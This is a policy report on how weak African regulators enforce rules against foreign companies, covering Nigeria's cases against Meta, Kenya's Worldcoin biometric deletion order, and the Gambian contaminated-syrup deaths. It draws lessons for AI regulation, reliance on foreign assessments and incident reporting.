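The Advertising Regulatory Council of Nigeria (ARCON) fined a local company, Facebook Nigeria Operations Limited, 60 billion naira (about $37 million, based on Techpoint Africa's total). The Federal High Court in Lagos struck down the fine on 18 June 2026. The judge ruled that the council had exceeded its legal powers and denied the company a fair hearing, according to Business Hallmark's *Court voids ARCON’s N60bn penalty against Facebook Nigeria*. Both a defender and a critic of the judgment acknowledged that the council had also failed to prove how the local company was legally related to Meta, according to allAfrica's *Presidential Aide's Defence of Facebook Judgment Sparks Debate* (2026).

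This difficulty could arise with any multinational. The regulator can reach a local subsidiary, but the subsidiary may not run the service or be responsible for it, and the parent company that is responsible has most of its assets abroad. The competition commission had pursued Meta and WhatsApp themselves, under a statute that covers anyone who supplies services into Nigeria. Its long exchange of letters with Meta also gave it a record to show the tribunal when the company complained of an unfair hearing. The council appears to have lost because it had not done this groundwork, which requires careful lawyers more than engineers or a large budget.

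The council also had limited political support. O'tega Ogra, an aide to Nigeria's president, called the ruling a victory for the rule of law. He is also vice-president of an advertisers' association that has clashed with the council over reforms. The marketing specialist Ewa Izuchukwu replied that Ogra had made the presidency appear to side with Meta against a federal regulator. Two years earlier, the law firm Templars (2024) had described a bill that would exempt digital advertising from the council's vetting rules and penalties. The council would have less reason to expect help if it tried again, though none of this shows that politics influenced the judge.

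### Private claims

In January 2026, a Nigerian rights organisation, the Laws and Rights Awareness Initiative, and five individuals sued Meta over behavioural advertising. They won on 25 September, 254 days later. *Meta loses Nigerian privacy suit over behavioural ads, must pay $100,000* (Rijo, 2026) says the High Court of Lagos State ruled that accepting general terms of service is not consent to profiling, and that a contract with users does not give Meta a lawful basis for it. The court also ruled that Meta had sent personal data abroad without authorisation. The private claimants thus won a ruling on two of the points that the data protection commission had given up eleven months earlier.

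The claimants asked for $200 million in damages and got $100,000, which is far too little to deter Meta by itself. The order on conduct could matter more. Meta had to stop unlawful processing of the claimants' data, bring its Nigerian data operations into line with the privacy act, and file a sworn statement by 20 November that it had done so. The claimants could challenge a false statement, but they might struggle to recognise one without access to Meta's systems.

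By early December, the press seems not to have reported that Meta had filed a sworn statement or an appeal. Court filings do not always reach the press, so Meta may have filed either one. An appeal could still overturn the first-instance court's judgment.

Private claimants also have to prove their cases. Agbo (2026), in *Court dismisses $25 million privacy suit against Meta in Imo*, reported in the same week that a judge had rejected another user's claim for lack of evidence that Meta had violated her privacy or processed her data unlawfully. The Lagos case depended largely on whether Meta's published terms gave it a lawful basis, which the judge could decide from documents. It is much harder for a claimant to show what happened to her data inside Meta's systems. Private suits may therefore help make up for a weak regulator when the breach is visible in a company's own terms, but they are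 likely to be much less useful otherwise. Izuchukwu also cites a judgment against Meta in a suit by the lawyer Femi Falana.

### Where each case stopped

The four main cases stopped at different steps, and probably for different reasons.

| Case | Where it stopped | Likeliest reason |
|---|---|---|
| Data protection commission | It withdrew its sanction before the court ruled | Will, perhaps combined with doubts about winning |
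| Competition commission | It won the first appeal but has not visibly collected the fine | Leverage |
| Advertising council | The court struck down its sanction | Legal capacity |
| Lagos claimants | They obtained an order, but compliance is unconfirmed | Too early to judge |

The first of these diagnoses is the least certain. The data protection commission had enough capacity to investigate for 17 months, issue detailed orders and hire senior lawyers. It also had roughly the same leverage over Meta as Nigeria's competition commission, which did not settle that year. This suggests the two regulators differed in will. But the competition commission already had a tribunal ruling in its favour, while the data protection commission still had to answer Meta's complaint about an unfair hearing, the kind of complaint on which the advertising council later lost. If the data protection commission's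 lawyers expected to lose, a weak settlement was better than nothing, though that would not explain why it kept the terms secret.

The competition commission's case is better evidence about Nigeria's leverage over Meta, because the commission had the law, the proof and the tribunal on its side and still ended up negotiating. In the condition for compliance, the chance of proof was close to one, but the share of the fine collected was still zero, as far as outsiders can tell. Meta mainly needs the state not to block it, whereas a telecoms operator such as MTN, which Nigeria also fined, needs a licence and spectrum from the state. The Irish regulator's billions in uncollected fines are a reason for caution, since long appeals delay payment in rich countries too. But Ireland is still defending its fines in court, while Nigeria has already withdrawn one set of orders and is reported to be discussing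 a settlement of another.

Ndatse told Premium Times in April 2026 that there was no strong evidence that Meta had noticeably changed how it treated Nigerians' data. Nigerians do have privacy notices and consent options, but these are part of Meta's global system, which Ndatse attributed to stricter regulation in places such as Europe.

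## Kenya's order to Worldcoin to delete biometric data

Kenya has a better claim to success against a foreign technology company than Nigeria, whose cases produced no clear evidence that Meta had changed its conduct. In January 2026, Kenya's Office of the Data Protection Commissioner (ODPC) announced that Tools for Humanity had erased eye and face scans collected in the country, as the High Court had ordered. Tools for Humanity runs a digital identity project called Worldcoin (now World), which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, co-founded in 2019. The scans were on servers abroad, so the ODPC had to check the deletion outside Kenya.

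### What Worldcoin collected

Worldcoin aims to give each person a single digital identity that proves they are human. Its agents photograph a person's face and irises with a device called the Orb. Software turns the iris image into a code, which the company stores and compares with the codes of later applicants so that nobody can register twice. In mid-2023 crowds queued in Nairobi for a scan because each new user received 25 of the project's cryptocurrency tokens, then worth about 7,000 shillings ($50). More than 350,000 people in Kenya signed up, a quarter of the worldwide total, according to *Kenya High Court’s Worldcoin Determination*, an analysis by CIPIT, a research centre at Strathmore University in Nairobi.

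In *Republic v Tools for Humanity Corporation (US) & 8 others* (2025), Justice Roselyne Aburili of the High Court of Kenya found several breaches of the 2019 Data Protection Act. The Act requires an impact assessment, which covers the risks to people and ways to reduce them, before any high-risk use of personal data. Tools for Humanity sent the data protection authority an assessment in June 2022, a year after the company began scanning, and the authority considered it inadequate.

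Consent under the Act must be free, specific and informed. Aburili ruled that the tokens put pressure on poor people to agree, that agents had installed the app and accepted the terms on users' behalf, and that one consent covered several uses. The authority told the court that one of those uses was training AI models on the iris images. The company replied that taking part was voluntary. The ruling on the tokens is probably the easiest part to dispute, since many lawful services offer something of value in return for data. But the consent would still have been invalid without it, because users could not accept one use and refuse another, and some had never seen the terms.

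### Seventeen months of warnings

The authority learned in March 2022 that the company was collecting scans and sending them abroad. On 23 June it told the company to restrict processing for 60 days or until it showed a clear lawful basis, whichever came later. The company stopped Orb sign-ups in July but kept its app running, and called the delay disproportionate. On 14 September its lawyers told the authority that it would go ahead with processing. The 60 days had passed, but the authority had not accepted any of the legal grounds the company had offered. The next day, the authority issued a certificate of registration to the company's German arm.

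Companies must register before processing personal data in Kenya, so the registration certificate was the data protection authority's main leverage. The authority gave up that leverage while the company was openly defying it. It registered the American parent in April 2023. In May it ordered both companies to stop collecting scans, and in June they disputed its reasons. The mass sign-ups followed and ended on 2 August, when the government suspended the project.

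Justice Kanyi Kimondo blamed the authority's "laxity" in the High Court of Kenya's *Office of the Data Protection Commissioner v Tools for Humanity Corporation* (2024). The authority had cancelled the certificates in September 2023, which Kimondo called an attempt to cover up its negligence. That may be too harsh, since a small office could easily have handled registrations and investigations separately, but holding back one certificate would not have taken much money.

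### A suit that the regulator supported

In August 2023 the Katiba Institute, a Kenyan organisation that litigates on constitutional rights, sued over Worldcoin's collection of biometric data, with the Law Society of Kenya and three other groups. Kenya's Data Protection Act lets only people whose data is at stake complain to the data protection authority, so the groups could not use its complaints procedure. The company argued that the groups should have asked the authority to investigate on its own initiative. The judge, Roselyne Aburili, let them sue directly because Kenya's 2010 constitution allows anyone to go to court in the public interest. Similar groups in countries without such a rule might not get a hearing.

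The authority was formally a respondent, but it supported most of the groups' case. Much of the evidence came from its letters to the company, and Aburili wrote that its detailed account had persuaded her. The groups won a stronger remedy than the authority had imposed. In September 2023 the authority had ordered the company to simplify its consent process and stop agents from operating users' phones, among other changes. On 5 May 2025 the court ordered the company to erase the scans within seven days, under the authority's supervision. The Kenyan groups would have struggled to prove the company's defiance without the authority's files, unlike the private claimants in Lagos, who could rely on Meta's published terms.

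Late in the case, the company also objected that nobody had properly served court papers on it abroad. Aburili rejected this because the company had agents in Kenya and a Kenyan law firm that had defended the case without protest. Anyone suing an AI provider that has no agent in the country would normally first need the court's permission to serve papers abroad.

### Eight months for a seven-day order

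The deadline was 12 May 2025. That month the government disclosed an affidavit in which the company said it had already deleted the data in 2023, according to Biometric Update's *Kenyan MPs want proof of biometric data deletion claim by World*. This is hard to reconcile with the court record. On 1 September 2023 the company wrote to the authority to explain where it was storing the data. A judge had by then barred it from losing or altering any of the data, and in January 2024 Kimondo ordered it to preserve everything. If the company did delete the data in 2023, it probably broke the first order and could not have obeyed the second. Members of parliament asked who would verify the affidavit, and officials said independent checks were under way.

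The Kenyan newspaper Nation reported in *Worldcoin* that by November, officials had travelled to Germany to supervise the deletion. If there was still data to delete, the affidavit was wrong. The court then told the authority to confirm publicly, within seven days, that it had supervised the deletion. The authority gave its confirmation on 20 January 2026, eight months after the original deadline (Nairobi Law Monthly, 2026). The Katiba Institute accepted the result and commended the authority for ensuring full compliance.

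It is unclear why the officials went to Germany. In its September 2023 letter, the company said it stored the iris codes in the United States and the images in Italy or South Africa. It may have moved them later, and Nation reports that the court heard of transfers to German servers. Or staff at the German subsidiary may have remotely deleted files stored in other countries while the Kenyan officials watched. The authority confirmed that the company "has deleted all biometric data previously collected from Kenyan citizens", but its announcement, as quoted in *Why Worldcoin has deleted data collected from Kenyans* (Kagonye, 2026), doesn't include a method or a number of records.

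### What an inspector abroad can check

An official can watch an engineer delete records, then search the database for them and read the system's logs. These checks cannot rule out a copy in a backup or on another company's servers, so any regulator has to rely partly on what the company tells it.

Even a regulator close to the company may ask for little more than written confirmation that data has been deleted. Bavaria's data protection authority, BayLDA, supervises Worldcoin's European business. In a published decision (BayLDA, 2025), it reprimanded the Worldcoin Foundation for storing iris codes as plain text for nearly ten months. It also ordered the foundation to erase codes collected between July 2023 and December 2024, and to confirm and explain the erasure in writing. The period for complying starts only when the decision becomes final, and the company had said it would appeal, according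 to BayLDA (2024). Kenya's authority sent people to watch the deletion, which is stronger evidence than the company's written confirmation.

Kenya could also have tested the deletion without access to any server, by asking a few of the original users to volunteer for a new scan. The system is designed to reject anyone whose iris code is on file, so a rejection would have been strong evidence that their codes had not been deleted. If the system had accepted them, it would have meant that their codes were probably gone from the live database, though the company might still have held copies elsewhere. Nobody appears to have reported such a test.

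A regulator like the one Kenya's unpassed AI bill proposes would find it harder to check a model held abroad than to check that scans had been deleted. A set of scans needs to be deleted only once, but a developer may change its model every few weeks, so an inspection soon goes out of date. An inspector could record a digital fingerprint of the model's file, but would then have to establish that the developer uses the same file to answer people in Kenya. Officials in Nairobi could test the model's behaviour through the public service, much as Nigerian investigators documented WhatsApp's pop-ups, but they could not learn from those tests what data the developer had used or which safety tests the model had failed.

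Aburili ordered Worldcoin to erase "personal biometric data" but did not mention models trained on that data, and the company may have trained one. In 2022 it described the first phase of its project to the authority as a "Field Test or Machine Learning Phase". If the Kenyan scans improved its software, Worldcoin could obey the order in full and keep the improvement.

### The authority's means and its caseload

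In 2022 the authority projected a 76% gap in its resources. Two years later KIPPRA, a Kenyan policy research institute, found that the authority's budget was still well below those of its counterparts abroad, according to The Star (2024). *Enforcing data privacy in Kenya and Nigeria* (Juma and Faturoti, 2025) describes the authority as adequately resourced and argues that it has overcome many of its early limitations, citing its high-profile cases in 2023. But Worldcoin was among the most prominent of those cases, and the authority let the sign-ups grow for months after finding the project unlawful. The number of cases is better evidence that the authority is active than that it can make a large company obey.

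The authority's plan for 2025 to 2029 would cost 12.6 billion shillings (about $97 million), according to The Standard's *Data protection office launches Sh12.6 billion privacy plan*. The annual average would be many times what the median African authority had in 2018, but the plan doesn't guarantee the funding.

The authority reportedly issued more than 110 decisions in 2025. ODPC's *Clavers Lemein Tanyassis versus Bluesky Drycleaners* (2026), a case about unwanted marketing messages, began as complaint number 2,024 of 2025. If complaints are numbered in order, the authority received at least 2,024 that year and issued roughly one decision for every 18, though it may have settled or rejected many of the others.

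The authority does not seem to publish a breakdown of its cases by local and foreign company, but the known cases are mostly about business done in Kenya. Juma and Faturoti report that 54% of the 555 complaints it formally admitted concerned digital lenders. It fined one lender, Mulla Pride, 2,975,000 shillings (about $20,000) for repeatedly calling and texting people about other people's loans. Some lending apps have foreign owners, but they need approval to operate, and Kenya had approved only about 32 of more than 400 applicants. The caseload may reflect a lack of leverage over other foreign companies. It may also reflect what people complain about, because they notice a lender's calls more readily than a transfer of their data abroad.

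The authority's fines are too small to deter a large company. The maximum is 5 million shillings (about $36,000 at 2023 rates) or 1% of annual turnover, whichever is lower. In September 2022 the German arm of Tools for Humanity told the authority that it had no revenue, so 1% of its turnover would have been zero. By comparison, the tokens offered to 350,000 Kenyan users were worth more than $15 million. Juma and Faturoti found that Kenya's authority issued more decisions in 2023 than its African counterparts, but its fines came to only about $124,700. They prefer Nigeria's formula for major companies, which is the higher of a fixed sum and 2% of revenue. That formula would allow larger fines, but Nigeria has yet to show that it can collect large fines from Meta.

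### Worldcoin and Clearview

Since the fines were so low, Worldcoin must have had other reasons to comply. It had little to lose by deleting the data, because the Kenyan sign-ups were about 3.5% of the 10 million it had reported worldwide by early 2025. It probably also hoped to return to Kenya. Prosecutors had closed the criminal inquiry without action before the judgment, as Kagonye reports, but the court had barred further scans until the company met the Act's conditions. Worldcoin needs Orbs, local agents and premises to sign people up, and the Kenyan police can reach all of these.

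Italy lacked the leverage over Clearview AI that Kenya had over Worldcoin. Clearview is an American company that copies photographs of faces from the internet and sells police forces a tool to search them. In 2022 Italy's data protection authority fined it €20 million and ordered it to delete its data on people in Italy. The company ignored the penalty. Italy's regulator is much richer than Kenya's and had European privacy law behind it, but Clearview had no office in Italy and could keep collecting Italians' photographs from abroad.

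Kenya's order was also easier to comply with than Italy's. Kenya's court asked for no money, and Worldcoin could presumably tell which users had signed up in Kenya. Clearview faced a large fine and would have had to work out which of its billions of photographs showed people in Italy. Leverage may therefore not explain the whole difference in outcome, but without it Italy had no way to make Clearview pay. A company that sells access to an AI model online would be harder to pressure than Worldcoin, because it would have no scanners or agents in the country for the police to stop, but easier to pressure than Clearview if it had many paying customers there.

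## Contaminated medicines and reliance on foreign regulators

Nigeria and Kenya acted against companies that were already operating there, whereas medicines regulators try to act before a product is sold. In most countries, a company may not sell a medicine until the regulator has reviewed evidence about it and approved it for sale, a step called registration. This gives even a small country some leverage over a foreign manufacturer, because officials can stop an unregistered shipment at the port. The Gambia, a West African country of about 2.4 million people, had such a rule in 2022, but unregistered cough syrups from India still got into its shops and poisoned dozens of children.

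Many countries make up for a shortage of specialists through reliance, in which a regulator uses another regulator's assessment when making its own decision. The Gambian case shows which failures reliance can prevent.

### How the syrups got through

Maiden Pharmaceuticals, a company in the Indian state of Haryana, made the four syrups, one for nausea and allergies and three for coughs and colds. The syrups contained diethylene glycol and ethylene glycol, solvents found in antifreeze and brake fluid that can destroy the kidneys. Syrup makers normally use glycerin or propylene glycol, which cost more. *Acute Kidney Injury Among Children Likely Associated with Diethylene Glycol–Contaminated Medications* (Bastani, Jammeh and colleagues, 2023) notes that investigators of earlier poisonings suspected manufacturers of swapping in the cheaper chemical. How the solvents got into Maiden's syrups is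 still unclear.

India had the first chance to catch the problem. Its health ministry said in October 2022 that Maiden had permission to make these products only for export, and that importing countries usually test what they buy. Bastani and colleagues, who investigated the outbreak for the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Gambian health ministry, warn that exported medicines may face laxer standards than those sold at home, and that poor countries may lack the staff and money to test imports. Each government could therefore leave the testing to the other.

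The Gambia's Medicines Control Agency had no laboratory to test the four syrups. A statute had authorised a national laboratory years earlier, but the health ministry never set one up, according to Samateh (2023), the health minister's statement on a presidential task force's findings. The task force also found that the importer, Atlantic Pharmaceuticals, had not registered the syrups. The pharmacist who signed off on the shipment had not checked the manufacturer's background.

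A parliamentary committee had earlier concluded that Atlantic followed all the import rules, as Jaiteh reported in a Gambian newspaper. The task force is more likely to be right because, according to The Gambia Journal, Atlantic's head later testified that the four syrups were not among the Maiden products his company had registered.

Officials could have stopped this shipment without a laboratory, although the lack of one got much of the attention afterwards. A clerk with access to the register of medicines and the authority to hold the goods could have checked the shipping papers against it. The agency may have lacked will as well as capacity. *Doctor Bittaye confirms AKI outbreak linked to paracetamol syrup* (Manneh, 2026) reports that the chief medical director of the main hospital told a court that some of the agency's staff owned pharmacies. He was describing a perceived conflict of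 interest, not evidence that anyone improperly let the syrups through.

### How investigators found the cause

The syrups arrived in The Gambia on 21 June 2022. On 26 July, a kidney specialist at the country's only teaching hospital told the health ministry about a cluster of young children who had stopped producing urine. The ministry had no baseline to compare the cluster with, because the country did not routinely collect figures on kidney injury. There had also been floods, and officials at first suspected an infection from dirty water.

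Doctors then noticed that some children got worse after taking certain medicines. The ministry told the public to stop using paracetamol syrup on 7 September, 43 days after the specialist's warning, and added promethazine syrup soon afterwards. It had no laboratory results yet, and Samateh recalls that people criticised the bans for that. Meanwhile, the World Health Organization (WHO) helped send samples to Senegal, Ghana, France and Switzerland, and tests confirmed the solvents in the four Maiden products. On 5 October, 106 days after the syrups entered the country, WHO warned other countries in its *Medical Product Alert N°6/2022* (2022). Health workers went from house to house collecting bottles, and the outbreak was over by November.

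WHO drew $470,000 from its emergency fund for the response, according to the WHO Foundation's *When Children Began Dying of Kidney Failure, WHO Acted Fast*. That is nearly as much as the median African data protection authority's budget for 2018.

The government counts 70 deaths, but investigators could not link every one to the syrups. An international committee reviewed 56 fatal cases. It confirmed solvent poisoning in 22 and considered it likely in at least 30 more, according to The Wire, an Indian news site that obtained the committee's report. *Causes and risk factors for an acute kidney injury outbreak among children* (Bittaye, Byakika-Tusiime and colleagues, 2025) compared 63 children who had fallen ill with 258 from the same villages who had not. Of the sick children, 37 had taken at least one of the four syrups, compared with 16 of the others. The researchers attribute at least 60%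 of cases to the syrups. They think most of the rest had other common causes and were noticed because doctors were looking harder.

The study relied on parents' memories months later, and many could not name the medicines they had given. Some of the sick children with no recorded exposure had probably taken the syrups too. These gaps leave doubt about which children took the syrups, but not about whether the syrups were poisonous. Tests of 34 products from other manufacturers found no contamination, and new cases stopped after the recall.

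In December 2022, the head of India's drug regulator wrote to WHO that the syrups had not directly caused the deaths and that Indian tests had found no contamination. But Indian inspectors took those samples in India, while the laboratories working with WHO tested products collected in The Gambia, which are better evidence of what the children drank.

### Who was held liable

The Gambian government permanently revoked Atlantic's import licence, dismissed the head of the Medicines Control Agency, ended the deputy's contract, and sent the task force's report to the police. It had authority over these people and companies but not over Maiden, which denies that its products were at fault. The government could ban Maiden's products, but a manufacturer that exports to many countries can do without a market as small as The Gambia's. Indian authorities stopped production at Maiden's factory in October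 2022.

Families of the dead children are suing Maiden, Atlantic, the agency, the health ministry and the attorney general for 15 million dalasis per child, roughly $200,000. The state claimed immunity, but the High Court ruled against it in October 2024 (Dem, 2024, *Court rules that gov't is liable to be sued in AKI case*). The court was ready to hear closing arguments at the end of July 2026 (Manneh, 2026, *Court sets date for final brief adoption in AKI case*). No judgment appears to have followed by early December. Even if the families win, they may have to ask an Indian court to make Maiden pay.

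The Gambia opened its national laboratory in June 2026, four years after the outbreak, according to allAfrica's *Gambia* (2026). The World Bank supported the project. The laboratory can test what importers declare, but it won't help much with medicines that bypass the register unless inspectors also take samples from shops.

### Further deaths in India

Weak controls in the exporting country can also harm its own people. In September 2025, WHO picked up reports of clusters of child deaths in India. On 8 October, India's drug regulator told WHO that it had found diethylene glycol in at least three syrups made by three companies, according to WHO's *Medical Product Alert N°5/2025* (2025). The regulator said the affected children had reportedly taken the syrups.

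After the Gambian deaths, India began requiring tests in approved laboratories before companies could export cough syrup. The rule did not apply to syrup sold within India, so it could not protect Indian children. The 2025 deaths show that a manufacturer could still sell contaminated syrup three years after the well-known Gambian poisonings. They do not show that the export rule failed, because WHO had no reports that any of the three products had left India, as QUAMED's *WHO Medical Alert* notes.

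India's authorities had far more power over these manufacturers than The Gambia had over Maiden. The Indian authorities revoked the licence of one manufacturer, Sresan Pharmaceutical, and arrested its owner, according to Moneylife's *WHO Flags Coldrif, Respifresh TR and ReLife Syrups, after Child Deaths*. An importing country depends on the exporting country to use that power, and in the Gambian case India disputed that there was any wrongdoing to punish.

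Bittaye and colleagues list contaminated children's medicines in other countries too, including Indonesia, Uzbekistan, Iraq and Cameroon, with products or ingredients from India and China. WHO issued seven alerts about contaminated liquid medicines between October 2022 and the Indian deaths, according to South First, an Indian news site.

### How WHO grades medicines regulators

WHO grades national medicines regulators on a scale from 1 to 4. Its assessors check a long list of indicators covering functions such as registration, inspection, laboratory testing and side-effect monitoring. At level 1 a country has some elements of a regulatory system, and at level 2 its regulator performs some of the essential functions. Level 3 means a "stable, well-functioning and integrated" system, and level 4 means an advanced one that keeps improving.

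In August 2026 Mozambique became the tenth African country to reach level 3, according to allAfrica's *Mozambique Achieves Who Ml3 for 'Having Well-Functioning Regulatory System'* (2026). The other nine are Egypt, Ethiopia, Ghana, Nigeria, Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Tanzania and Zimbabwe. More than four-fifths of African countries are still below level 3, which WHO treats as adequate. WHO has estimated that about seven in ten regulators worldwide are also below it.

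WHO's grade for a regulator covers only certain products. WHO has put India's regulator at level 3 for vaccines, so the grade gave no assurance about cough syrup. A grade also describes the regulatory system, not each medicine that passes through it.

The list includes Ghana and Rwanda, neither of which had opened its promised AI office by April 2026. A country can evidently have a capable regulator in one field and none in another. Medicines regulators have had decades to develop, a shared standard to work towards, and help from WHO and from donors who buy medicines and want them to be safe. AI regulators have had little of this so far.

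Bad medicines are common where regulators are weak. In 2017 WHO pooled about 100 surveys and found that 10.5% of medicine samples from low- and middle-income countries were substandard or falsified. Substandard medicines come from authorised makers but fail quality standards, as the Gambian syrups did, while falsified ones misrepresent what they are or who made them. The 10.5% figure is rough because many of the surveys did not use random samples and most tested malaria drugs and antibiotics.

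### How reliance works

A full review of a medicine takes chemists, doctors, statisticians and factory inspectors. Few small countries can employ enough of them, and it makes little sense for fifty countries to each inspect the same factory. Several arrangements let countries share the work.

In **prequalification**, WHO assesses products itself. A manufacturer submits data on a product's quality, safety and effectiveness, and WHO reviews the data and inspects the factory. If the product passes, WHO adds it to a public list that United Nations agencies and other large buyers use. The programme concentrates on products that poorer countries need, such as vaccines and drugs for HIV, tuberculosis and malaria. Donors often buy only from the list, which gives manufacturers a strong reason to take part and gives WHO leverage that a small country does not have.

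A prequalified product still needs national approval, which can take years if the regulator repeats the full assessment. **Collaborative registration** is meant to prevent this repetition. The manufacturer applies to the national regulator and allows WHO to share its full assessment and inspection reports in confidence. The regulator checks that the product is the same one WHO assessed, considers any local concerns, and aims to decide within 90 days, though it can still refuse. A similar procedure covers products that a trusted national regulator elsewhere has approved.

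WHO also publishes a list of regulators that others can trust, called WHO-Listed Authorities. It included 39 agencies by August 2025 (WHO, 2025). The list is based on assessed performance and is replacing an older category of "stringent" regulators, which were mostly from rich countries. WHO also has a list of medical device regulators, and it leaves users to decide whether to rely on a listed authority and to take responsibility for that decision (WHO, 2026).

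The **African Medicines Agency**, based in Rwanda, is supposed to coordinate joint reviews and factory inspections by experts from several countries, but national regulators keep the power to approve or reject a product. This follows the advice in the economics of regulation to share scarce experts between countries. The African Union adopted the agency's treaty in 2019, and it came into force in 2021. The agency appointed its first director-general only in 2025, so it is probably too new for anyone to have measured its effect on the quality of medicines.

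### What reliance has achieved

Delay was a serious problem before these arrangements spread. *Speeding Access to Vaccines and Medicines in Low- and Middle-Income Countries* (Ahonkhai, Martins and colleagues, 2016) found that a product typically took four to seven years to go from its first application, usually in a rich country, to final approval in sub-Saharan Africa. A 90-day decision saves a great deal of time, but the two figures are not directly comparable because the longer one includes the wait before a company applies in Africa at all. Collaborative registration can shorten that wait only if quick decisions encourage companies to apply sooner.

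In a survey of malaria medicines in six African countries, published in 2011, WHO found that more than a quarter of the samples it fully tested failed, but fewer than 4% of the prequalified ones did. Some of this difference is likely due to selection, since a manufacturer that can pass a WHO inspection was probably making better medicines to begin with. The list still helps buyers identify better products, but selection makes the survey weaker evidence that prequalification improves factories.

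### Objections to reliance

One objection is that reliance keeps weak regulators weak. People learn to assess medicines by assessing them, and a regulator that always uses foreign reports may never be able to tell when one is wrong. It would also lose its source of reports if the foreign agency lost its funding or turned to other priorities. Defenders reply that reliance frees local staff for work that nobody abroad will do, such as inspecting pharmacies and testing the medicines on sale. Collaborative registration also gives national assessors the full reports, which they can learn from. The reply is convincing only if the regulator moves its staff to that local work, and a government could just as easily take reliance as a reason to cut the regulator's budget.

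Another problem with reliance is that a foreign regulator decides for its own population. In 1999 a manufacturer withdrew a vaccine against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea, from the American market because it caused a rare bowel obstruction. American children seldom died of rotavirus, so even a small risk was hard to justify. In poorer countries the virus killed hundreds of thousands of children a year, and the vaccine might have prevented far more deaths than it caused. A medicine that keeps for two years in Sweden may also spoil sooner in Banjul's climate. WHO designed prequalification with such differences in mind, and the European Union's medicines agency has a procedure for assessing products intended for use elsewhere. National regulators can also ask for extra data, though each request takes some of the time that reliance was meant to save.

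The Gambian case bears most directly on a third objection, that an assessment covers a product on paper and not the bottles in a particular shipment. A factory can pass an inspection in March and buy a contaminated barrel of solvent in April. Reliance alone cannot solve this problem. Importing countries also have to test samples, or have a neighbouring country with a laboratory test them, and they need a system for reporting bad reactions in patients.

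Reliance would probably not have saved the Gambian children. A rule allowing only medicines that WHO or a trusted regulator had approved would presumably have barred the four syrups, but the law already barred them because Atlantic had not registered them. Reliance helps a regulator decide which medicines to allow, but someone at the port still has to enforce the decision.

### Tests without a pass mark

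Once the bottles reached a laboratory, chemists could settle in days what doctors had been debating for weeks. They knew which chemicals to look for, had a standard method of measuring them, and could compare the result with a published limit. Pharmacopoeias, the reference books of medicine standards, allow at most 0.1% diethylene glycol in the glycerin used in syrups. *Protective factors against acute kidney injury in children* (Barrow, Bittaye and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Gambian syrups contained 7.1 to 24.8 milligrams per millilitre, which is very roughly 1% to 2% of the whole product. A country without a laboratory could rely on one abroad because laboratories in, for example, Ghana and Switzerland could measure the same bottle and agree that it failed.

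Most AI rules have no equivalent of the 0.1% limit. The EU's AI Act, for example, requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them with standardised methods that reflect the state of the art, and to reduce serious risks, but it does not set a score that a model has to reach. Two competent laboratories could get the same results from the same tests on a model and disagree about whether the provider had complied. A weak regulator that relied on their reports would still have to make the hardest judgement itself, and then defend it in court against a company with better experts.

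The contrast is less sharp for new drugs, because no single number determines whether a cancer drug's benefits justify its side effects, and regulators sometimes disagree. Reliance still works because the foreign regulator has made a decision and given its reasons, and a smaller regulator can adopt that decision. An AI regulator can rarely do the same, since few governments approve or reject general-purpose models before release. A foreign evaluation may give it plenty of data about a model but no decision to adopt.

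Legislators could set pass-or-fail standards for some AI systems. They could set a maximum error rate for face-matching software, measured on a fixed set of photographs, or require a chatbot to tell users that it is a machine. Even a small office could check the chatbot, and it could borrow a laboratory to test the face-matching software. A limit on a model's ability to help someone build a weapon is much harder to write, because researchers disagree about how to measure the danger and the models change quickly.

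Limits of this kind also tend to come after a disaster. Diethylene glycol in a liquid medicine killed more than 100 people in the United States in 1937, about a third of them children, and chemists have known to test for it ever since. A laboratory that checked only the amount of active ingredient in the Gambian syrups could have passed them.

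## Reporting of drug reactions and data breaches as a test for AI incident reporting

The first warning of the Gambian poisonings came from a kidney specialist who noticed a cluster of sick children. Most countries ask health workers to report any suspected reaction to a medicine, so that warnings don't depend on one alert doctor. AI incident reporting rests on the same idea, and it looked like the cheapest of the three AI instruments to enforce because the company supplies the facts. Experience with reporting drug reactions and data breaches shows how much information a regulator with few staff gets when it asks, and what it can do with that information.

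### From the clinic to Uppsala

A health worker, patient or drug company that suspects a drug reaction reports it to a national centre, often part of the medicines regulator. The centre reviews the report and forwards it to the Uppsala Monitoring Centre in Sweden, which runs WHO's global database, VigiBase. *Adverse Event Reporting with Immune Checkpoint Inhibitors in Older Patients*, which used the database, describes this route. Nobody has to prove that the medicine caused the reaction. A single clinic may see a rare side effect once and dismiss it, but it can stand out among the more than 35 million reports that VigiBase holds, according to *Peripheral Neuropathy Associated With Proteasome Inhibitors and Immunomodulatory Drugs*.

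Africa has nearly a fifth of the world's people but supplies less than 1% of drug reaction reports, according to *Safety Profile of Medicines Used for the Treatment of Drug-Resistant Tuberculosis*. The benchmark for a national system is 200 reports per million people a year. In 2015 the highest African rates were in Cape Verde (165), Namibia (119) and Eritrea (104), followed by Kenya (39) and Tunisia (32), while Tanzania's was 1.68. These figures come from *Effectiveness of a structured stimulated spontaneous safety monitoring of medicines reporting program*, a Tanzanian study. Income explains part of the pattern. For vaccines, higher-income countries tended to report to VigiBase more often in 2018, and high-income countries reported more serious reactions, according to *Progress in Immunization Safety Monitoring*. But Eritrea, one of the world's poorest countries, had more than twice Kenya's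 rate.

Nobody knows how many drug reactions go unreported, but hospital records give a rough idea. *Inconsistent Country-Wide Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions to Antimicrobials in Sierra Leone* cites a worldwide analysis in which drug reactions caused between 4.9% and 41.3% of hospital admissions. If a country had 20,000 admissions per million people a year, the lowest estimate would mean that reactions caused 980 of them. Kenya's 39 reports per million would cover at most 4% of those 980 admissions, and Tanzania's 1.68 per million would cover fewer than one in 500.

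### What makes people report

Reporting can rise quickly from a low base. Tanzania ran a programme of training and encouragement, and reports of drug reactions rose from 2 per million people in 2018 to 85 in 2019. The study compared only the years before and after, so something else may have contributed, but few other causes could produce a fortyfold rise in a year. The 2019 rate was still less than half the benchmark.

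The best evidence is a randomised trial in 367 Ugandan health facilities that treated people with HIV (Kiguba, Ndagije and colleagues, 2025, *Adverse drug reaction reporting with the Med Safety app in Uganda*). Pharmacists trained staff at every facility to report on paper and online, and the researchers sent them all reminders for six months. Staff at half the facilities also learned to use a phone app. Those facilities sent 10.6 reports per 100,000 patient-months, compared with 5.9 at the others. After adjusting for differences between facilities, the researchers estimated that the app increased reporting by 73%, and it still seemed to help after two years.

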